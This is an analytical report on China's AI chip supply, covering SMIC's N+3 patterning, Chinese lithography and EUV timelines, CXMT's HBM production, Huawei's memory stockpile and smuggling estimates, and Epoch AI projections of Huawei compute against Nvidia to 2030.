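SMIC's densest process in mass production is N+3, which it uses for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut through one of these processors and measured it. Its transistors have fins, thin upright strips of silicon that carry the current, spaced about 32 nm apart. A DUV machine can't print lines that close together in one exposure. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes them in stages:

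1. A lithography machine prints a set of ridges 128 nm apart.
2. The factory coats the ridges and etches the coating away everywhere except on their sides.
3. It removes the ridges. Two thin walls remain for each one, so the spacing is now 64 nm on average.
4. It coats these walls and repeats the process, which halves the spacing again to 32 nm.

Engineers call this self-aligned quadruple patterning. SMIC also appears to use it for the lowest metal layer, where the wires are 32.5 nm apart. TSMC's N6, the closest comparable process, has wires about 40 nm apart there and needs only double patterning.

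Quadruple patterning adds to the cost because it requires more masks, the templates that carry the pattern, and leaves less room for error. The report that SemiWiki reposted forecast that SMIC would charge about 50% more than TSMC for 5 nm production.

In return SMIC gets about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculate for N6. This density comes partly from patterning and partly from layout changes, such as placing electrical contacts directly above the working part of a transistor to save space. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also found N+3 denser than SMIC's previous process but well short of the leading commercial 5 nm processes.

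TSMC's N3P is about twice as dense as N+3, at 224 million transistors per mm². At those densities, the 950's two dies could hold about 90 billion transistors on N+3, while the same area on N3P could hold about 180 billion. Huawei can make up the difference by using more silicon, but that quickly gets expensive at SMIC's yields. In the illustration, doubling the die from 400 to 800 mm² cuts the yield from 35% to 12%.

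Density is also a weak indicator of power consumption. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power phone core does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5 watts. They blame the gap on both the older process and Huawei's core design.

SMIC can probably make still denser chips with DUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's N5, which entered production in 2020. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970 in late 2028. N+4 would require quadruple patterning on another layer of wiring. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible by itself, but together the changes make N+4 a harder step than N+3 was. N+4 will also take more machine time per wafer, so the same factory could produce denser chips but fewer wafers.

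### Where more wafers could come from

Moving capacity from phone processors to Ascends would be the quickest way to get more Ascend logic dies. At the illustrative yields, switching 1,000 wafers a month would provide enough dies for about 300,000 more Ascend 950s a year, but SMIC would make nearly 4 million fewer phone processors. Patel and colleagues argue that China can accept this loss because other phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, still have access to TSMC. But Huawei would lose phone sales, and phone processors suit SMIC because small dies yield well. Huawei has little reason to switch while it lacks the memory to finish more Ascends.

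New factories will add capacity more slowly. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. The *Financial Times*, as cited by TrendForce, reported in 2025 that one factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026. Once fully running, the three together could make more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time.

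Their progress since then is hard to verify. Nikkei's February 2026 report, also cited by TrendForce, described Huawei-linked firms in southern China as still "preparing" to make advanced chips. One of them, Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, was aiming for processes more advanced than 10 nm. Another, PengXinWei, had become a base for research and pilot production, which is still far from being a factory that surpasses SMIC.

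Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, because the government told it to. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts Hua Hong's expected capacity at several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. At the yields above, that could add several hundred thousand AI chips a year, though yields are usually lower when a factory first starts using a process.

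All these factories need lithography machines, and for now they mostly use ASML's. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, is meant to stop sales of the older ASML model that some Chinese factories can still buy for 7 nm production. Patel and colleagues suspect that Chinese firms may have diverted more than $30 billion of imported chipmaking equipment to factories that weren't supposed to have it.

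China probably already has enough chipmaking machines to meet the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 in principle. SMIC's warning about idle equipment suggests that getting steady output from them is harder. If foreign suppliers stop selling machines to China, later growth will depend on whether China can build its own.

### Chinese DUV machines

China has started to build immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by placing water between the lens and the wafer. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that mass production had begun, led by a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The planned output is small for mass production, at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). TrendForce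 also reports that the bank UBS expects high-volume production in two to five years and compares China's present ability with ASML's in about 2004.

A Chinese lithography machine may work but still not be good enough to make Ascend dies. In 2025 SMIC was reportedly testing a 28 nm machine from Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked toolmaker. AI Futures Project considers it comparable to ASML's machines from around 2007. ASML took 8 more years to release a model suited to 7 nm, and TSMC started 7 nm production 3 years after that. Adding those 8 or 11 years to 2025 would put Chinese machines in commercial 7 nm production between 2033 and 2036. AI Futures Project also measured how long the whole industry took to get from early DUV tools to 7 nm, and counted forward from China's first efforts to get a range of 2032 to 2038.

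Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to use domestic lithography machines, because ASML's give better yields and process more wafers. But domestic toolmakers need factories to use their machines so they can find out what goes wrong in production. Export controls may partly solve this problem, since a factory that can't buy from ASML has to use whatever machines it can get.

### The timetable for Chinese EUV

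In December 2025, Reuters revealed a Chinese EUV prototype that fills almost an entire factory floor. Its builders completed it in early 2025 with parts from older ASML machines. It can generate EUV light, but TrendForce reported in September 2026 that it had yet to produce a working chip. Reuters reported that the Chinese government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but that people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

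AI Futures Project's base rates suggest a much later date for commercial production. It compares the prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC used EUV to make 5 nm chips. If China takes as long, it would reach the same stage between 2037 and 2039. Counting from the start of serious Chinese work on EUV instead gives 2038 to 2044. UBS also thinks China is unlikely to have EUV machines within a decade.

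Some forecasts that seem faster are compatible with these dates. AI Futures Project notes that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030. ASML's machines fit that description from 2006 to 2019.

The best evidence from late 2026 concerns one component, a prototype 15-watt EUV light source that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled in October. The company says that 90% of it is Chinese-made, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the light source performs far below what commercial chipmaking requires. A weak source makes the machine slow, because each patch of wafer needs a certain dose of light. A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and moving stages, and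 it has to run reliably for months.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that export controls are futile. Ahn recalled the stir China caused some years earlier with a DUV machine, but had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

China could plausibly develop EUV machines faster than ASML did. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. They can also study ASML's machines, hire its former staff and rely on state funding without having to make a profit. But ASML worked with the world's best chipmakers and with suppliers that already led in optics and lasers, many of which have no Chinese equivalent. Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the domestic market for the light-sensitive coatings used with older DUV machines,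 and they have barely begun work on coatings for EUV.

The late 2030s therefore seem a reasonable central estimate for EUV production at scale, with a real chance that it comes several years sooner. The base rates come from a single company, which developed EUV without modern AI. AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up the software and simulation work, and perhaps later the experiments, but doesn't estimate how many years this would save.

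## High-bandwidth memory as the limit on production

Huawei probably has enough logic dies for the Ascends it will finish in 2026, so its output depends mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it can get. The Chinese government seems to agree. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked American officials in trade talks in 2025 to relax their controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to expand production.

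### Why memory speed matters so much

In decode, a language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the chip has to reread the model's parameters for each token. The parameters of a 50-billion-parameter model take up 50 gigabytes if each is stored as an 8-bit number. Huawei's 950DT moves 4 terabytes per second, enough to read all the parameters 80 times a second, so it can generate at most 80 tokens a second for one user. The 950PR, which has the same logic dies but slower memory, can generate at most 32.

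Faster logic dies wouldn't help. Each parameter needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so writing 80 tokens a second takes 8 trillion operations a second. The 950DT can perform about 1,000 trillion, so more than 99% of its computing power would go unused.

Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads the parameters once and produces a token for each user. By the same arithmetic, a 950DT would have to serve about 125 users at once to keep its logic dies busy, and a 950PR more than 300. But each user's conversation adds data that the chip has to store and reread for every token. With long conversations, the chip can run out of memory capacity or bandwidth well before its logic dies are fully used.

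Slow memory matters much less in prefill, when the model processes the user's prompt. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every token of the prompt, so a 2,000-token prompt takes 4,000 operations per parameter. The 950PR can perform only about 625 operations in the time it takes to read one parameter, so its logic dies limit the speed of prefill.

Training involves both kinds of work. When a model learns from existing text, the chip processes whole passages at once, much as in prefill. In reinforcement learning, the model writes large numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, so memory speed matters more. Patel and colleagues were considering reinforcement learning and large-scale inference when they judged slower kinds of memory unsuitable for leading models.

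### Making HBM

HBM is fast because it has so many connections. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that CXMT is now trying to produce, has 1,024 data connections that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. That comes to about 1.2 terabytes a second from a single stack. To build one, a manufacturer takes DRAM wafers through four main steps:

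1. It etches deep holes through the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry power and data between the layers.
2. It glues each wafer to a carrier for support and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, thinner than most human hairs.
3. It cuts the thinned wafer into dies, trying not to crack or chip them.
4. It stacks 8 or 12 dies on top of one another and joins them with tiny solder bumps.

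Makers of ordinary memory also cut wafers into dies, but they can usually do without the vias, the carrier and the stacking. In HBM, one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If every layer has the same chance p of being sound and properly joined, then:

> yield of a stack = p^(number of layers)

With a 95% yield per layer, 66% of 8-layer stacks and 54% of 12-layer stacks work. With an 85% yield per layer, those shares fall to 27% and 14%.

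Sources told Reuters that CXMT's yield for HBM3E was only 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. If these are yields for 8-layer stacks, the yield per layer is about 84% at CXMT and 96% at SK Hynix. Manufacturers test dies before stacking them, so real losses aren't spread so evenly across layers, but the calculation shows how a moderate weakness in each layer can ruin most stacks. CXMT also has a reason to start with 8 layers, because at 84% per layer only one 12-layer stack in eight would work.

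CXMT can still buy much of the equipment for this work. According to Epoch AI's list of stacking tools, American controls cover the machines that fill the vias with copper and some of those that etch them, but put few limits on grinding machines and none on cutting machines. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT can get leading equipment for making vias from Japanese suppliers. The controls restrict the newest machines for joining HBM3 layers, but older machines can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT also bought years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List.

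CXMT can leave some of the stacking to packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu, which are building capacity to make the vias and stack the dies from its wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do this work in-house. CXMT's poor yields may therefore be due more to inexperience than to missing equipment, although Reuters notes that export controls prevent it from getting some of the most advanced machines.

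### How much of the stockpile was left

Huawei has so far relied mostly on foreign HBM. Of the 13 million stacks Patel and colleagues count, 11.4 million came directly from Samsung and the rest from other suppliers or by other routes. They estimate that these stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that Huawei got every stack, used them all in 910Cs and lost none in failed assemblies.

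Epoch AI makes allowances for all three. It assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80% of assembled packages work, and then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and in 2025. Its figures are in gigabytes, but they are easier to follow in stacks of 16 gigabytes each:

| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks that China acquired | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
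| Used for 300,000 910Bs (four stacks each) | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs (eight stacks each) | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The amounts used include stacks lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough to assemble 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

This remainder is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so modest changes in the assumptions change it a lot. Huawei could make about 410,000 more 910Cs, instead of 280,000, if it got 90% of the foreign stacks, or if it got 80% but 90% of its packages worked. But if it had already made 653,000 910Cs, the number that Patel and colleagues expected for 2025 alone, it could make fewer than 240,000 more.

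Epoch AI raises its 2026 forecast from 280,000 to 430,000 910Cs because it thinks Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which would have left enough in the stockpile for about 150,000 more chips. About a third of the forecast therefore depends on its estimate of smuggling, the weakest part of its model.

Huawei can't simply move the old stacks to its newer chips. Most are HBM2E, a slower generation, and hold 16 gigabytes. The 950DT has room for only four stacks, and each has to be faster and hold at least 24 gigabytes. This probably explains why Huawei would still be making 910Cs in 2026. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile to last until some time in 2026. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will need Chinese or smuggled HBM for any chip that requires fast memory.

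### Forecasts for CXMT and XMC

CXMT is already a large maker of ordinary memory. Its share of global DRAM revenue rose from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had practically all the revenue from HBM. CXMT has the wafers but still has to learn to turn them into HBM, and using wafers for HBM leaves fewer for the DRAM it already knows how to make.

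In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its DRAM lines to HBM, and they expected converting the lines and raising yields to take time. They called the forecast somewhat conservative.

SemiAnalysis has since estimated how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM each month, and Epoch AI bases its model on those estimates. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will shrink as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba make more chips of their own. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

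| End of year | CXMT's monthly HBM wafer starts | Share of CXMT's DRAM wafers | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | Huawei's monthly wafers, with XMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | | | |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% | 75% | 25,500 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% | 70% | 44,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% | 75,000 |

The assumption about XMC makes little difference, since XMC supplies only about an eighth of Huawei's Chinese HBM in this model. Huawei's share of CXMT's output matters more, and rivals are already competing for it. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, have been testing CXMT's HBM3E, according to Tom's Hardware. If Huawei's share in 2028 were 50% instead of 65%, Huawei would have a fifth less Chinese HBM than in the table.

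The wafer figures are monthly rates at the end of each year, and a chip is finished about five months after a factory starts the memory wafer. In that time the factory processes the wafer, the dies are stacked, and a packaging plant joins the stacks to the logic dies. Chips finished in 2026 therefore use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. CXMT started about 100,000 wafers in those twelve months if its rate rose from zero to 5,000 a month over the last five months of 2025 and then climbed steadily towards 30,000 by the end of 2026. Applying the rate of 30,000 a month to all of 2026 and ignoring the lag would give 360,000.

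On the same steady path, CXMT would start about 385,000 wafers for chips finished in 2027 and 725,000 for those finished in 2028. Supply would nearly quadruple in 2027, even though the monthly rate would not quite double during that year.

Epoch AI expects CXMT and XMC to supply enough HBM for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026. Each chip has four stacks, so if 80% of packages work, Huawei needs 1.2 million stacks. Adding the quarter of CXMT's output that goes to other firms brings the Chinese total to about 1.5 million stacks, or 37 million gigabytes. The 2 million stacks that Patel and colleagues forecast would hold 32 million gigabytes, at 16 gigabytes each. The two forecasts are close in total gigabytes, although 30,000 wafers a month sounds like much more memory than 250,000 chips a year.

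These numbers imply about 14 good stacks per wafer, which also fits CXMT's reported yields. If an HBM die is around 120 square millimetres, a wafer has room for about 500 dies, or 60 stacks, so a little under a quarter of the possible stacks would work.

Epoch AI thinks that by 2030 CXMT could reasonably be starting ten times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and that XMC, JHICC and Swaysure could also be making meaningful amounts. But each Huawei chip will need more memory too. The next one, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is twice as much as the full version of the 950DT has, and three times as much as the 96-gigabyte version that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. Huawei also plans to give the 960DT twice the computing power of the 950DT, but it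 would still have a third less compute per gigabyte than the 96-gigabyte version.

The 960DT's memory is also supposed to move 9.6 terabytes per second. Eight 12-layer stacks of HBM3E running at the standard's top speed would provide almost exactly that speed and capacity. CXMT struggles to make HBM3E, and Reuters' sources say its version performed more like the older HBM3 in tests. Huawei may be planning a different design, but it will need much better memory than CXMT has shown so far.

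### Chinese HBM in late 2026

On 31 August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware described this as risk production, an early run before a manufacturer commits to large volumes, and said mass production could follow in 2027. Two months later, Reuters' sources said that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and would begin limited production by the end of the year. Some customers received a revised version meant to improve yields. CXMT expected to charge more than foreign rivals for comparable memory, and it was going ahead with production because its customers couldn't get enough HBM elsewhere.

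In late November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. This is hard to reconcile with CXMT starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of December. CXMT may have enough machines for 30,000 wafers a month but not be using them fully, or it may be making older HBM that the news reports don't cover. But if its expansion is six months behind the steady path described above, it will start only about 235,000 wafers for chips finished in 2027, 40% fewer than planned. The forecast of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 also looks optimistic.

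Huawei does have some source of fast memory. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) recounts that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, announced two kinds of memory in September 2025, both designed by Huawei for the Ascend 950 series. HiBL 1.0, the cheaper one, is for prefill and recommendation systems, and HiZQ 2.0 is for training and decode. *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (东方财富网, 2026) says that Ascend 950 chips already carry this self-developed memory.

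Huawei's design and brand name don't show who makes the DRAM dies in its HBM. Downing reports that Huawei is shipping the memory but doesn't name a source for the dies. CXMT and XMC are the obvious candidates, but Huawei could also be using foreign dies or stacks that it got through unofficial channels.

The first data centre built on the 950DT began operating in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The project cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 per 950DT, so even if the owners had spent the whole budget on chips, they could have bought only about 7,500. Those would contain 30,000 memory stacks, which CXMT could have made in trial production or smugglers could easily have supplied. The data centre shows that the 950DT works, but it is little evidence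 that Huawei can make hundreds of thousands of them.

Huawei is also working on a more ambitious design, which it will present in February 2027 at ISSCC, a leading conference on chip design. The design joins five layers by hybrid bonding, which connects copper directly to copper instead of using solder bumps. It has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the HBM4 standard. 王 warns that hybrid bonding of whole wafers demands extremely flat surfaces and precise alignment, and that adding layers makes yield even harder to control. It isn't clear whether this memory is related to the kinds Huawei announced for the Ascend.

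As 李 explains, the conference accepts only designs that their makers have built and measured in silicon, so Huawei must have working samples. It could still be years from making them cheaply and reliably. CXMT will present papers there on new kinds of ordinary memory, DDR5 and LPDDR6, but the agenda lists no HBM papers from the company.

### The 950PR's slower memory

Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by designing a chip that probably doesn't need HBM. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as the 910C, but reads it only half as fast. Epoch AI thinks this memory is close to LPDDR, the low-power kind common in phones. A purported photograph of the chip shows what look like memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The timing also fits, because Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR early in 2026, when CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR but hardly any HBM.

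Chinese reports that describe the memory in both versions of the 950 as self-developed HBM don't necessarily contradict this. Huawei calls HiBL "high-bandwidth memory", but it could be a custom design that follows neither the HBM nor the LPDDR standard. CXMT could apparently supply enough of it for hundreds of thousands of chips, which is what matters for production.

An operator can use 950PRs to process prompts, a step called prefill, and then pass the results to 950DTs or 910Cs, which generate the answers. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 also suits this arrangement. It has about the same computing speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR, and Epoch AI suspects that American developers may be using it for prefill.

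The arrangement works best when prompts are long and answers are short, for example when a model reads a lot of code to find one error. A model that reasons at length before answering needs much more decoding, and extra 950PRs won't help much if the chips doing that decoding are already busy. The 950PR accounts for half the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 forecast but less than a third of their combined memory bandwidth.

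Patel and colleagues were therefore too quick to dismiss slower memory as a way to raise production, but they had reason to doubt how useful the resulting chips would be to developers. Huawei seems to share some of their doubts. The memory specifications in its plans through 2029 give no sign that it will rely on LPDDR again, according to Epoch AI, though it could change those plans if HBM stays scarce. New methods of running models might reduce the need for bandwidth, but Nvidia would benefit from them too.

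### Estimating smuggled HBM

Some HBM still reaches China despite the controls. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with chips that didn't work but contained Samsung HBM. The memory in such a package can be worth buying even if the logic die is useless. Patel and colleagues reported the scheme privately in January 2025 and publicly later. By September they believed it had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal, but they thought other routes might remain.

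Epoch AI uses the same two companies to estimate how much HBM smugglers bring in. Both publish their revenue every month, and analysts suspect that sudden increases came from sales of restricted HBM. Epoch AI treats all revenue above a normal baseline as smuggling and converts it into memory:

> smuggled gigabytes = (revenue − normal revenue) ÷ $15 per gigabyte

It then assumes that 80% of this memory goes to Huawei, in line with Huawei's share of China's AI compute production. That gives Huawei enough HBM for 150,000 910Cs in 2025, which let it save part of its stockpile, and enough for 80,000 950DTs in 2026. If 80% of packages work, as in the stockpile calculation, these numbers imply excess revenue of about $450 million in 2025 and $180 million in 2026.

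Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and says to treat it as a scenario. One reason for caution is that it assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, while Reuters' sources say that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. If smugglers charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, and Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 would fall by about 150,000 chips, or 10%. The $15 price is a cautious assumption when Epoch AI calculates what a much larger smuggling operation would cost, but here it raises the estimated volume.

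The choice of baseline could also exaggerate the amount of smuggling. Memory prices have risen sharply, so a distributor's revenue can go up even if it sells no more than before and every sale is legal. But the method could just as easily miss a lot of smuggling, because it covers only two companies and can't detect sales by private traders that publish no accounts.

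## Projections of total Chinese AI compute to 2030

Huawei supplies most of China's domestically made computing power, so most projections of Chinese output are projections of Huawei's output. Epoch AI's September 2026 model is the most detailed. Epoch projects that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of the 23 million it projects for Nvidia. Even in the model's optimistic case, Huawei remains far behind Nvidia in 2030.

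### Where the 2026 total comes from

Epoch AI works out how many chips each source of memory could support and adds up the results. Converting its chip counts into H100-equivalents shows how much each source contributes:

| Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 950PRs | 380,000 | 1.6% |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | 280,000 910Cs | 220,000 | 1.0% |
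| Smuggled HBM | 150,000 910Cs and 80,000 950DTs | 160,000 | 0.7% |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 950DTs | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| All | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 3.8% |

At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output reaches 6% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at nearly 200 times that of Chinese chips with Chinese HBM. That comparison leaves out the 950PR, although its memory probably comes from CXMT too. Chips with either kind of Chinese memory total 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output, which is a better measure of what China could produce if foreign memory ran out.

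Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei expects to ship in 2026, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The match is weak confirmation, because half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's own reported target for the 950PR. The chips may also be slower than Huawei promised. Its roadmap listed the 950PR at 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations per second) at 4-bit precision, but the first card to use it, launched in March, reaches 1.56, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). If every 950 fell short by the same proportion at 8 bits, Huawei's total would drop to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

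### Why the gap stays wide through 2028

For later years, Epoch AI assumes the foreign stockpile is gone and counts only chips with Chinese HBM. It estimates Nvidia's output from world HBM production and the share Nvidia buys, which it puts at 52% in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028. On these assumptions, Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Nvidia makes nearly 100 million.

The gap between the two companies is the product of two smaller gaps:

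> Nvidia's compute ÷ Huawei's compute = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

The ratio of usable HBM reflects how many memory wafers each company's suppliers process and how many of the resulting stacks end up in working chips. The other ratio depends on how much computing power the designer puts beside each gigabyte. Epoch AI's median estimates are:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
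|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Huawei's memory supply improves quickly because CXMT and XMC start from almost nothing, and Epoch AI expects their yields to rise as well. But Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, has less computing power per gigabyte of memory than the 950DT. At the 4 petaflops Huawei originally planned, it would perform about 14 trillion 4-bit operations per second per gigabyte. Nvidia, by contrast, is increasing computing power per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip of 2028, the Rubin Ultra, to have 38 petaflops and 256 gigabytes, or about 148 trillion operations per second per gigabyte.

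The 2028 comparison depends on those Rubin Ultra figures, which are uncertain. Early reports gave the chip about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, while recent ones mention as little as 192. If Nvidia returned to 1,000 gigabytes and doubled Rubin's speed to 70 petaflops, the chip would have less than half as much compute per gigabyte as Epoch AI assumes. The same supply of HBM would then give Nvidia less than half as much compute, and Huawei's output would be about 2% of Nvidia's instead of 1%. Epoch AI allows for such errors, and even at the extremes of its intervals, Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's.

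More importantly, the 2028 estimate omits any successor to the 950PR that Huawei might make if HBM stays scarce. Another 750,000 such chips, with the 8-bit speed planned for the 960, would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's total would still be under 2% of Nvidia's, about half the 2026 percentage. Huawei can make much more compute from Chinese parts each year and still lose ground overall, because it is also using up foreign parts that it can't replace.

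Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Its chips with Chinese HBM are forecast to provide 1.4% as much total bandwidth as Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Counting every Huawei chip in the 2026 forecast, including the 950PRs and 910Cs, raises that year's figure to nearly 6%. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT with 4 terabytes per second costs about $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 with 8 costs $40,000. At those prices the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, though the supply of 950DTs is limited.

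### More memory by 2030

Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030 and use more of it for HBM. Epoch AI's more optimistic case assumes that all Chinese memory makers together start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. In this case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output. Nvidia will presumably make more by 2030, so Huawei's output would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's that year.

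The case's wafer assumption is optimistic, since some estimates put China's total DRAM capacity at only 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. If the same share went to HBM, the range would fall to between 8 and 13 million.

Epoch AI's projection is also optimistic about Huawei's chips. It assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980 in 2030, with 16 petaflops at 4-bit precision and 384 gigabytes of memory. That is eight times the speed of the 950, but SMIC's N+4 process is only about 20% denser than N+3. Without a more efficient design, each 980 would need nearly seven times as much silicon as a 950, or about 13 dies of 400 square millimetres. Making 15 million H100-equivalents would take about 3.7 million of these chips. At the illustrative yield of 50 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have to process about 80,000 wafers a month for Ascends alone, as many as Patel and colleagues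 expected from all its advanced lines in 2027.

Yields and designs will probably improve, so this doesn't rule the case out, but it means logic dies could become scarce again once memory is plentiful. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figures through 2028 are upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short before HBM does.

In another Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese firms could supply to it. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. At $15 per gigabyte, the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, over 200 times the value of the smuggling in the 2026 forecast.

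The scenario is implausible, as Epoch AI says, but it shows how much the difference between the two companies' chips matters by then. In the 2028 projection, Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei. If Huawei added ten times its domestic supply to what it already had, the two companies would have equal amounts, but Nvidia would still produce nine times as much compute.

### Other projections

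McGuire's December 2025 projection is simpler, assuming a number of chips for each year without modeling memory or wafers. In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The aggressive case doubles each number. McGuire measures compute by total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For Huawei's Ascend chips, this measure gives the same proportions as H100-equivalents, so the table below converts his 2026 figures to H100-equivalents.

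*AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) quotes a range from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The range is in B300-equivalents and compares Huawei's output with all US production, not just Nvidia's.

| Projection | Chinese output | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026, all memory | Huawei: 880,000 H100-equivalents | Nvidia: 23 million | 3.8% |
| Epoch AI, 2028, Chinese HBM only | Huawei: about 1 million H100-equivalents | Nvidia: nearly 100 million | about 1% |
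| McGuire, median, 2026 | Huawei: 1 million chips, or 650,000 H100-equivalents | Nvidia: 6.75 million chips | under 3% |
| McGuire, median, 2027 | Huawei: 2 million chips | Nvidia: 10.1 million chips | 1% |
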